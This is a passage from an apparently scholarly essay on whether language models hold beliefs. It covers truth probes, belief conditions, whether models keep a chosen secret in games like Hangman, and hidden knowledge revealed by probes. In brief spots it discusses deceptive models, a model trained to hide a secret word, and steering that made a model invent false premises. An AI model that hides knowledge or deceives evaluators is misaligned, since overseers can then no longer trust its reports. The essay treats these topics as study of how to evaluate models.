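A better way of hiding the negation might fix this particular failure. It wouldn't fix the problem that other properties satisfy the same constraints. For any proposition, the probability that it is true and the probability that it is false add up to 1. Take the proposition that *x* is true and commonly believed, and write *P*(*x*) for "*x* is commonly believed". Then

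$$\Pr(x \land P(x)) + \Pr(\lnot x \lor \lnot P(x)) = 1$$

A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would therefore look just as consistent as one that detected truth.

Farquhar and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features satisfy the loss equally well. For example, a probe could set *p*(*x*⁺) to 1 and *p*(*x*⁻) to 0 for every question with an even number of words, and do the reverse for the rest. Each pair then adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is exactly zero. The probe only needs to be able to tell from the activations which group a question is in.

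Despite the proof, training may still settle on truth in some networks if truth is the most prominent feature that fits. But Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that contrast-consistent search and similar methods picked up other prominent features instead. Researchers have continued to work on the approach. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) examines the features that remain prominent after the subtraction step, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still starts from the original loss.

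The loss also makes it harder to separate the four states a model can be in. Suppose a model is undecided about whether Marsh is married, and a probe outputs 0.6 for "married" and 0.4 for "not married". The loss for that pair is 0.4², or 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce it to 0.0001, whatever the model's actual credence. Training therefore pushes the probe to treat every proposition as affirmed or denied, which leaves no place for "undecided" or "no attitude". Later researchers have trained activation probes with a third category.

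### Uniformity

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector, and the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If a single direction separated true from false sentences in every subject, evaluators could find it using sentences about cities, where they know the answers, and then use it to read the model's beliefs about job candidates, where they don't.

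A model might instead tag geographical truths along one direction and arithmetical truths along the opposite direction. If its tags were accurate and coherent in both subjects, and it used them in its answers, it would meet every condition except uniformity. It would be strange to deny that such a model had beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would have them in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful to us. So when an activation probe that works on statements about cities fails on statements about marriages, the model may just represent marriages differently.

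They report some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark sometimes found that even affirmative and negative statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions. They also found that probes for more complex logical combinations worked better at later layers, perhaps because a model has to evaluate "A" and "B" before it can evaluate "A and B". Evaluators might still get a useful form of uniformity if they knew which layer to read for each sentence.

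### Use

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a stock forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about whether a price will rise or fall. By reversing what the uncle says, the forecaster gets accurate, coherent predictions for every company. But these reversed predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys stocks based on his original ones. An activation probe could similarly extract the truth from a network that never uses it. The condition of use therefore requires that the model tend to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

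Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by intervening on its activations, as in patching. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, it was probably using the representation.

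An activation probe can succeed where an intervention fails. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studied sequences of symbols from a process with hidden states, where the "belief" is the probability that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state. A linear probe recovered these probabilities well from the activations of OLMo-2-1B. But intervening on the activations failed entirely, even when the researchers replaced the whole activation vector at a layer.

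*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), which studied when models retract answers they have just given, found the opposite for a representation of whether an answer is correct. Models tended to keep answers that their activations represented as correct and retract those represented as incorrect, even when the representation was wrong. Shifting the activations toward "correct" suppressed retraction, and shifting them toward "incorrect" strongly promoted it. This is good evidence that the models use the representation, and it shows that an internal state can guide a model's behavior even when the state is wrong, as a false belief would.

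Such tests are harder to interpret when we don't know what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein note that an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would give different answers. If shifting a model's representation of Marsh's marriage changes what it writes about her, we need some idea of the model's goal to know whether a change in belief would have had the same effect. Part of the difficulty that Smith and colleagues raised about inferring beliefs from behavior therefore applies to the representational view too.

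### Testing all four together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four conditions. They used linear activation probes on the running vector that passes through the layers and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, which supports accuracy. Steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports use. Training the probes on diverse data gave directions consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. Coherence, measured with calibrated probes and by applying probes across datasets, was only moderate across models.

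The coherence may be only moderate because the models tag a sentence and its negation inconsistently, or because the probes read consistent tags imperfectly. Negation is an obvious possible cause, given how badly it affected the earlier probes, but the overall finding doesn't establish the cause. Either way, evaluators whose probe reads "Marsh is married" as true shouldn't assume that it would read "Marsh is single" as false.

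The result on uniformity suggests that narrow training data partly caused the earlier failures. It is weaker evidence that models have one general representation of truth, because a probe trained on many subjects might combine several narrower representations into a direction that works fairly well across those subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for individual heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

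### A belief that nobody has tested

Suppose again that no evaluator has asked whether Marsh has a sister. On the representational view, the model is already in one of the four states with respect to that proposition, and an evaluator with a good enough test could in principle find out which one. Entering "does not believe" in the blank cell of the results table would be a guess about the network.

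The status can be definite without being all-or-nothing, because the four conditions come in degrees. A model might have a fairly coherent representation of the sister but use it only sometimes. The conditions also apply more readily to a general way of representing truth than to a single tag. Evaluators would therefore need to check the probe on many other propositions, preferably including some about people's families, before trusting its reading about the sister.

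An interpretationist can reply that a state which never affects conduct is not a belief. If the supposed belief about Marsh's marriage makes no difference to any answer, bet or action, attributing it to the model doesn't help us predict anything. Herrmann and Levinstein can agree with much of this, since a representation that the model never used would fail their fourth condition. But a state that never affects conduct may still be able to. A model may encode a fact that it doesn't express when asked the usual questions but might express under a different prompt. An interpretationist can count that as a belief too, as long as attributing it helps us predict what the model would do under the other prompt.

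The two views disagree about models that behave alike but work differently. Suppose one model answers every question about Marsh by consulting a single representation of her marriage, while another gives the same answers through many unrelated mechanisms. An interpretationist would say that both models believe she is married. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that the first does, but would think it much less helpful to attribute the belief to the second. The answers that Smolin and Wilder predicted so well don't show which kind of model produced them, because a latent variable can fit the answers without corresponding to anything in the network. An evaluator who only wants to predict similar answers can ignore this difference, but it matters to one who plans to change the belief by editing the network, because an edit that works on the first model might change only a few of the second model's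 answers.

Evaluators who read a model's internal activations still face the problem that a test question can create the state they find. To read an activation that bears on Marsh's sister, they have to run the model on a text that mentions her.

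## The view that there is no settled answer until the question is asked

On a third view of belief, a model sometimes forms its answer only while replying to a test question, and before that there is no answer for an evaluator to find. For example, the model may have no attitude about Marsh's sister until someone mentions her.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue for this view using the game of twenty questions. Suppose a person asks a chat model to think of an object without naming it. The model replies that it has one in mind and answers the person's yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up and asks what the object was, the model names a violin, which fits all its answers. The person then regenerates the reply, so the model runs again on the same conversation. This time it names a guitar, which also fits.

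Someone who had been thinking of a violin would have named the violin both times. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model never chose an object. It kept each answer consistent with the earlier ones, and each answer narrowed the set of objects it could name at the end.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a more precise version of the argument. With fixed parameters, a model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed. Suppose researchers ask a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". They keep the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, at zero until they ask for the number. Every run then has the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state. If they raise the temperature for the last reply and get 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference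 must have arisen during that reply.

This rules out the possibility that the secret differed between runs before the question was asked. But every run may have favored 7, with sampling occasionally picking something else. Shkolnikov himself warns against treating a sampled reply as the model's preference. If a model gave "violin" a probability of 0.95, twenty regenerated replies would include one other object on average. A single reply of "guitar" therefore proves little, so evaluators should regenerate the reply many times and look at the distribution of answers.

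Even if a model names the violin every time it is asked to reveal its secret object, it may not have chosen the violin in advance, because the request adds new text and so changes the model's state. Shkolnikov raises this objection to an experiment by Luo and colleagues, who interrupted a guessing game at different turns to ask the model for its secret. The model's answer drifted over the game, and they took this to mean that its belief was changing. But the answers show only what the model favored after it was asked.

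### A character with unsettled details

Shanahan and colleagues think the character a model plays is like the object in the game of twenty questions. A prompt that describes a helpful assistant fits many possible assistants, who would differ in their opinions, their tempers and what they know. On their account, the model maintains a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one, and each reply narrows it. They compare this to improvised theater, where a performer works out who the character is during the scene.

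They call the model together with its sampling program a simulator, and the characters simulacra. They say the simulator has no beliefs of its own, while a character can appear to have them. They focus on models trained only to predict text. Further training on instructions and replies makes one kind of character much more likely than the rest, so the distribution of characters is probably narrower for current chat models, though it needn't be narrow on every subject.

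If Elena Marsh were a character in a novel that never mentioned her family, there would be no fact about whether she had a sister. An author who gave her a sister in the sequel would be adding to the story. Likewise, a conversation about cello recordings may leave open whether the assistant in it believes that Marsh has a sister. If a user asks and the assistant says yes, that reply settles the matter for the rest of the conversation.

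Unlike a novel, which contains no information about how likely its author was to invent a sister, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the probability that it would say yes is fixed before the user asks. An interpretationist could count a strong and stable disposition of this kind as a belief. The disagreement is sharpest where the disposition is weak, or where a small change in the question would reverse it.

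### Weights, conversation or character

If a belief can form during a conversation, we also have to ask what the belief belongs to. The main candidates are the weights (or parameters), the conversation and the character.

The weights last the longest, but they can write as people who disagree with each other. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives the example of a sentence that starts by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else an author with this belief would think, even though the belief is presumably false and rare in the training text. The same weights can also continue an article by a botanist, and it would be strange to say that they believe both authors. Still, most of a model's knowledge comes from training, so Smolin and Wilder expect different conversations with the same weights to usually share many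 beliefs.

Their experiment with saved pieces of reasoning somewhat supports the view that the conversation is the believer, but a conversation can contain several believers. If a user asks for a dialogue between a priest and an atheist, the conversation doesn't have a single belief about God.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, argue that the belief belongs to the character. They are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the lasting companion in a chat is an illusion. One step of a conversation might run in a data center in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, connected only by a transcript. Birch compares this to a clinic where patients see a new doctor each time. No patient would accept that a detailed transcript of the last appointment made the new doctor the same person.

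Keeling and Street answer that two running copies of a model are exact functional duplicates, unlike two doctors. If the second doctor had the same memories and dispositions as the first, we would probably accept that the two were psychologically continuous. They admit that this reply doesn't cover services that send different questions to different models. Their main reply is that the character was never inside the model. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, one player acts as a ruthless queen and another as a bard, and both keep track of what the queen wants and believes. Keeling and Street think that a user and a model jointly create the assistant in the same way. They think its beliefs are real because we can't efficiently predict the conversation without them.

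They suggest that this reply also works against the argument from superposition. The reply explains how an assistant can keep its manner and opinions while the hardware changes, but it doesn't supply the missing object in twenty questions, because the user doesn't know what the object is and nothing in the model has fixed it. The user and the model may both treat the assistant as having chosen something, just as both players may agree that the queen has a secret that neither has invented yet.

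*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines a character's beliefs and intentions by behavioral tendencies and measures how they develop over a dialogue, so evaluators can study characters without resolving this dispute. What counts as the believer still affects how widely a result applies. If the belief belongs to a character, evaluators who test a model under one system prompt may learn nothing about the same weights under another, as in the earlier case where Gemini was told it was Qwen.

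### Guessing the number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that claim to have a secret behave as if they do. Each conversation began with an instruction to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 and the model's acknowledgement that it had. The researchers then asked whether the model's number was one particular number, and started a new conversation for each trial.

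Suppose that a player picks a number *x* before hearing the question and answers honestly. When asked *Q*ᵢ, "Is it *i*?", the player says yes exactly when *x* equals *i*. The probability of a "yes" to that question is therefore the probability that the player picked *i*. The player always picks exactly one number, so these probabilities add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Pr(\text{yes}\mid Q_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Pr(x=i)=1$$

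The player may have favorites. Someone who picks 7 half the time will say yes to 7 more often and to the other numbers less often, but the total stays the same. However, the first step requires that the choice of *x* not depend on the question.

Huang and colleagues tested 17 models, with 200 trials for each number, and the total was below 0.05 for eleven of them. GPT-4.1 denied every number in all 2,000 trials, which no honest player with a number in mind could do. Huang and colleagues propose that "no" is the more natural reply to each question taken alone, because any single guess is probably wrong. This explanation is simpler than supposing that a model had a number and lied about it, though that is also possible.

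Three models had totals close to 1: Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98, one version of GPT-4o at 1.085, and Llama 3.1 405B at 1.195. With 200 trials per number, the standard error of the total is at most about 0.07, so the first two results are compatible with a total of 1. But a model with no memory and no secret would also have an expected total of 1 if it said yes at random one time in ten, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. A total of 1 is therefore only weak evidence that a model has a secret, although a total far from 1 is evidence against it.

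Huang and colleagues' results for other ranges suggest that GPT-4o passed by luck. A player who really picked a number would have had a total of 1 for every range. With two numbers to choose from, GPT-4o denied both every time. With three, its total was 2.18, so it said yes to nearly three-quarters of the questions. Its total was 1.6 with five numbers, 2.025 with nine and 0.08 with twenty.

The results at low temperature are harder to interpret. With ten numbers and a temperature of 0.1, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, to 6 in 8.5% and almost never to anything else. A player who nearly always picks 7 would produce these figures, but so would a model that hasn't picked a number and tends to say yes when it sees a 7. Huang and colleagues conclude that changing the sampling settings doesn't change their overall finding, but their test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

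Asking about all ten numbers after the same opening would be more informative. A player with a secret number would say yes exactly once. The memoryless model would do so with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and in the other games it would say yes to several numbers or to none.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues asked models to think of an object and then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with others in volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A model failed if its answers ruled out all 60 objects on a list, for example by claiming that its object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o-mini failed all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its games without failing. Shanahan and colleagues' description of a model that keeps its answers consistent therefore overstates consistency in long games, at least with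 these models.

The failures are weaker evidence that no object was chosen. When the researchers told GPT-4o at every step what the object was, it got through only 21% of the games, and 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of all the objects. So a model may contradict itself because it is bad at comparisons, or at following a very long conversation, whether or not it has chosen an object.

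### Can a model play Hangman?

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, claim to prove that a model which sees only the transcript can't keep a secret. In Hangman, the host picks a word and shows a blank for each letter. After each guess, the host fills in the places where that letter occurs. Write *H*ₜ₋₁ for the conversation before turn *t*, *x*ₜ for the player's new guess and *y*ₜ for the reply. An agent without private memory draws its reply from a distribution π that depends on nothing else:

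$$y_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid H_{t-1},\, x_t)$$

Baldelli and colleagues set two requirements. The replies must all be correct for a single fixed word, and the transcript must leave at least one other word possible until the rules of the game determine the word. They prove that no agent of this kind can guarantee both.

The proof compares two games with the same transcript but different secret words, say "planet" and "garden", which both fit a row of six blanks. If the player guesses P, the agent hosting the game should fill in the first blank if the word is "planet" and report a miss if it is "garden". But the agent sees the same text in both games, so it must draw its reply from the same distribution, which can't always give the correct reply in both.

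This proof doesn't exclude an agent whose secret is a fixed function of the transcript. Consider a model that answers every game of Hangman as if the word were "planet". Its replies depend only on the transcript, and all of them are correct for that word. After the player guesses E, the board shows an E in fifth place, which still allows "garden". But this model never plays the imagined second game, in which the same transcript hides "garden", and it satisfies both requirements as Baldelli and colleagues define them.

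The theorem therefore needs the stronger requirement that the secret can vary while the transcript stays the same. Baldelli and colleagues nearly concede this in an appendix, where they note that a model that always takes its most likely token after a fixed prompt would settle on a single secret. A model that samples could do so almost as reliably if it gave "yes" a probability near 1 for "planet" and near 0 for every other word. The secret could also differ between games. The model could use one word after opening with "Great, let's play!" and another after opening with "Okay, I've got one." A human opponent couldn't work out the word from the greeting, but someone with a copy of the model could.

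Baldelli and colleagues tested whether actual models do anything like this. They played four turns of Hangman with each model and then split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked about five candidates that fitted the board, including the revealed word, and allowed only "yes" or "no". The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, denied the other four and hadn't given the word away earlier. They ran the same test on a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and answers questions about symptoms.

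The experiments used four open-weight models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, with 50 games per combination at a temperature of 0.3. In one comparison, the model could see all its private reasoning from earlier turns, which standard chat interfaces delete. In another, a separate step after each turn rewrote a short private note, such as a reminder that the word was "puzzle". The table gives the percentage of games passed.

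| | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, transcript only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, earlier reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, transcript only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, earlier reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

A model without a secret will sometimes pass by chance. If it says yes to each candidate independently with probability *q*, it confirms the revealed word and denies the other four with probability *q*(1 − *q*)⁴. This probability is highest when *q* is 0.2, at about 8%. A score of 12% means six games out of 50, and a guesser with an 8% chance per game would do at least that well about one time in five. The Hangman scores without private memory are therefore no better than we would expect from guessing.

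GPT-OSS 120B's 26% in the medical exercise is too high for this kind of guessing, so the model may have had a favorite condition. Baldelli and colleagues found that the revealed secrets clustered heavily, with "planet" the usual word and sarcoidosis the usual condition for this model. A model that revealed sarcoidosis, said yes to it with probability 0.9 and said yes to each alternative with probability 0.05 would pass about 73% of the time without any private memory. A strong enough favorite amounts to a fixed secret, which the theorem does not exclude. The low scores suggest that these models' favorites rarely controlled their answers so reliably.

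Models did much better at Hangman with private memory, so they could clearly follow the rules when they had a secret word to work from. Memory systems that only stored and retrieved parts of the public conversation scored between 0 and 14%, because the secret had never been in that conversation. The medical results are harder to interpret. Qwen3 32B scored only 18% even with the private note, but it tended to name the condition too early, which counts as a failure whatever the model remembers.

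In a small demonstration in November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 to host the game. The secret word in its visible reasoning summary was "GALAXY". When the player asked about the letter A, the word in the next summary was "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A. Gemini had picked a word and then lost access to it between turns, but an evaluator who saw only the replies might conclude that it had never picked one.

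This example limits what we can infer from the experiments. They show that a chat model often has no lasting secret when nothing records one, but the model may still be able to settle on an answer before stating it. A product that kept the earlier reasoning could behave quite differently. Shanahan and colleagues had already noted that a hidden monologue, or an encoded message in the visible conversation, would easily fix the problem.

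But a model can also record an answer only after the question is asked. Huang and colleagues tried a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, rearranges and removes them over many turns, and finally reports two numbers that should match. Without written reasoning, the best model succeeded in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, succeeded in all 150. It could have invented four numbers at the last question and worked through the whole trick then, so its perfect score doesn't show that it had any numbers in mind earlier.

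### Settling on an answer before writing it

Other experiments have found that models often settle on an answer well before they write it. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no questions about sports, historical anachronisms, social conduct and logic. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before it began its written reasoning. On most tasks, given one question the model went on to answer "yes" and one it went on to answer "no", the probe scored the "yes" question higher more than 90% of the time.

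The logic questions were the exception, with scores from 69 to 88%. Written reasoning also tended to help most on these questions, so the models were probably working out many of the answers as they wrote. Whether an answer exists in advance seems to depend on how hard the question is for the model.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models by adding the probe's direction to their activations. This reversed the answer in more than half of cases and was more effective than equally strong steering in a random direction. The steered models sometimes produced false premises that supported the new answer. However, the researchers steered the models throughout the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the state at the start had already fixed the answer.

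Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar for actions. They gave two reasoning models requests and a list of software tools, and trained activation probes to predict whether the model would use a tool. Given one request where the model went on to use a tool and one where it didn't, the probes could tell which was which more than 90% of the time, before the model had written any reasoning. Steering changed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, while steering along an unrelated direction never did. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model produced reasoning in favor of setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

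Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the timing without training a probe. They gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers was even, and made it write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they computed how likely the model would be to write "yes" or "no" if it had to give the verdict immediately:

$$\delta = \log \Pr(\text{yes verdict}) - \log \Pr(\text{no verdict})$$

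Zhang and colleagues counted the model as committed once δ favored the eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88% to 12%, and didn't switch sides again. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before a reader could tell what the answer would be. It happened with wrong answers too, so δ tracked what the model was going to write rather than what was true. Steering the activations could shift δ but didn't reliably change the final answer. They caution that δ depends on the exact words allowed for the verdict and isn't a measure of belief in general.

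These findings count against the idea that a model has no answer until it writes one, but they are much weaker evidence against the idea that it has no answer until someone asks. In all three experiments, the question or request was already in the prompt when the researchers took their first measurement. In Hangman and twenty questions, by contrast, the model is supposed to have an answer before anyone asks about it.

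To test that claim, researchers could read a model's activations right after it writes that it has thought of a word. They would need to vary the wording of the opening, since identical openings give identical activations. If a probe on those activations could predict the word the model later revealed, and steering at that point changed the word, that would be good evidence of a choice before the questions. If the probe failed, the choice might still exist in a form the probe couldn't read.

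### Invented secrets and learned facts

The argument from twenty questions works because neither the user nor the model's training specifies an object, though training may make one more likely than the others. By contrast, the training text contains the answer to "Is Riga in Latvia?" many times over, and the resulting parameters are the same at the start of every conversation. If a user regenerates the reply, a capable model will answer yes again.

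Training can even give a model a lasting secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on many dialogues about one hidden word, such as "gold", in which the assistant gives hints about metaphors, jewelry and Olympic medals but refuses to say the word. This training encodes the word in the model's parameters, so the model doesn't have to invent a secret when the game begins, and an evaluator who hasn't asked about the word is missing something that already exists.

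Shanahan and colleagues would still resist saying that the model itself believes such facts. In their view, it answers that Paris is the capital of France because a knowledgeable assistant would. They also imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, so it names France as the champions. They compare this answer to a person stating a false belief in good faith, but explain it as the model playing someone from 2018. We can accept this account of who holds the belief without concluding that the answer is unsettled. Any well-informed assistant from 2018 would say France, so a distribution over such characters gives nearly the same answer as a single character.

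Facts about obscure people fall in between. Suppose the training text says nothing about Elena Marsh's family, and an evaluator asks for her sister's name. The model might answer "Clara" and then "Judith" when the reply is regenerated, much like the violin and the guitar. Before the question, the model had no attitude about the sister's name. It wasn't undecided between Clara and Judith, since it had never represented either as a candidate. The request for a name led it to invent one.

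A stable answer doesn't prove that a model has learned a fact, though. GPT-4o consistently favored 7 at low temperature, but it hadn't learned that the secret number was 7. Similarly, a model might always say that Marsh has a sister because most people in the biographies it was trained on had siblings. Regenerating a reply helps identify answers that vary, but evaluators need other evidence to find out why an answer stays the same.

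The question can also affect how firmly a model holds an answer. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates the content of a belief from its weight, which is how much evidence it takes to change it. Researchers told models how often an event occurred, then gave them new observations. When they measured the belief with one question, no amount of new evidence changed it. When they used another question that should have had the same answer, the stated rate carried only as much weight as 54 observations. So even where a model's present answer is settled, there may be no single fact about how strongly the model believes it.

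Evaluators should therefore be careful not to assume that an untested attribute is already true or false of the model. For "believes that Riga is in Latvia", there is probably a state of the model that they haven't examined, but for "believes that Marsh has a sister", there may be only a tendency to answer one way or another if someone asks. They could estimate that tendency by asking in many fresh conversations and reporting the share of each reply. Those shares would describe how the model responds to the question, but wouldn't show that it had a view beforehand.

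## When a model fails to give an answer, does it lack the knowledge?

Suppose Elena Marsh is married to Paul Orton, and evaluators ask a model for her husband's name. In a hundred separate conversations, it names other people or says it doesn't know. The training text may never have mentioned him. The model may have learned his name but be unable to produce it in reply to that question. Or its developers may have trained it not to reveal the name. The hundred replies could look the same in all three cases.

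### A prompt gives a lower bound

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studied BERT, an early model that fills in blanks in sentences. For "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the correct answer, second. For "___ released the DirectX", it ranked Microsoft first. An evaluator who tried only the first sentence would have concluded that BERT didn't know who made DirectX. Jiang and colleagues therefore argued that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

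"How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" measured how far better prompts could raise the lower bound on a model's knowledge, using facts about 41 relations such as religion, record label and place of death. With one handwritten prompt per relation, the smaller version of BERT filled in 31.1% of the blanks correctly. With a weighted combination of that prompt and others drawn from Wikipedia, it got 39.6%. The figure was 52.6% when a fact counted as known if at least one of about 40 prompts worked. Even tiny changes could matter a great deal. For example, replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a prompt about players' positions raised accuracy on that relation by 23 percentage points.

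However, a correct answer can be a guess, so these figures are lower bounds only for facts that are hard to guess. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%, partly because more than half of the people in the native-language questions spoke French. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, that strategy scored only 2.2%, and the better prompts raised BERT's score from 22.8% to 26.6%. The better prompts therefore did help, but less than it first appeared. The 52.6% is the least reliable figure, because each extra prompt is another chance to guess correctly. Independent guesses with a one in ten chance of being right would produce at least one correct answer in 40 prompts more than 98% of the time.

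### Ranking the right answer without producing it

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models encode facts that they don't express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question *q*, they pair each correct answer *a* with each plausible wrong answer *b*, and count how often a scoring method *S* gives the correct one the higher score:

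$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\,b)\,\in\,\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

Here Ω is the set of all such pairs, and the indicator is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If *K* is 1, every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and Gekhman and colleagues say the model knows the fact perfectly.

What a model knows in this sense depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, scoring an answer by how likely the model is to generate it or to call it correct when asked. The internal method is a linear probe applied to the model's activations after it has processed the question and a candidate answer together. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

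One of the paper's examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how three methods scored six answers, using Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
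| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the model's own judgments did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

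But the probe's highest score was 0.465. If we read its scores as probabilities, it rated every answer as more likely wrong than right, including the two correct ones. A perfect *K* therefore shows that the probe can use the model's activations to rank the right answers above the others on the list, but not that the model treats them as true. Someone who had never heard of the B58 bus could also rank these answers perfectly by noticing "Volvo" in the question.

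The full experiment used Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with about 1,700 questions for each model. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, used another language model to mark them, and added the true answer if it hadn't come up. In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe ranked answers better than any external method. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, which was much better at judging answers than at generating them.

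For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% when the model also had to give the true answer a probability below 1%. With 1,000 samples, an answer with a probability of just 0.3% would appear at least once in about 95% of runs. A model asked repeatedly for the name of Marsh's husband might therefore never answer "Paul Orton", even if its activations would distinguish his name from wrong answers once it was in the text.

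### What the activation probe may have learned

These results depend on the probe, which Gekhman and colleagues trained on 2,000 other questions. During that training, the probe could have learned the test answers or a general trick for spotting right answers, and so scored well without detecting what the model knew.

The first possibility is unlikely. The researchers removed any training question that was also in the test set. For marriages, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. A linear classifier trained on this data would have had little chance to learn who the test subjects had married.

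The second is harder to exclude. For each training question, the correct example was the model's most likely answer, and the wrong example was an answer sampled at the high temperature of 2. Gekhman and colleagues chose wrong answers that the model had produced so that the probe wouldn't simply learn which answers the model was likely to produce. But answers sampled at that temperature may also contain stranger names or odder formatting, and a probe could learn to score normal-looking answers higher. The true answers in the test set came from a database, where names are usually in a standard form, so such a probe would tend to rank them highly, even for facts that the model had never learned.

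To test for this, the researchers could add a decoy alongside "Paul Orton", such as the name of another musician's husband from the same database. If the probe ranked the decoy first as often as the true answer, it would be responding to the form of the name. Gekhman and colleagues don't report such a control, so the 40% gap may overstate what the models know. Formatting seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the sampled wrong answers included many ordinary names, but we can't tell how much it explains.

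Even a perfect probe would measure recognition, because it reads the activations after the candidate answer has entered the text. The network may detect a match between Marsh and Orton only when it processes both names together. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2%, for the model's ordinary answers, to 23.7%. When they also added the true answer to the list, it rose to 32.0%.

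### One passage and four questions

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used only the models' replies, so they could also test commercial models whose activations are not public. They tested each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways.

To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, usually about 100 words. The model had to continue the text in one version and answer a question placed after the passage in another. To test whether the model knew the fact, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked for the thing that came second in the original text, and two asked for the thing that came first. The model answered each test question eight times and passed it if more than half of the gradable answers were correct.

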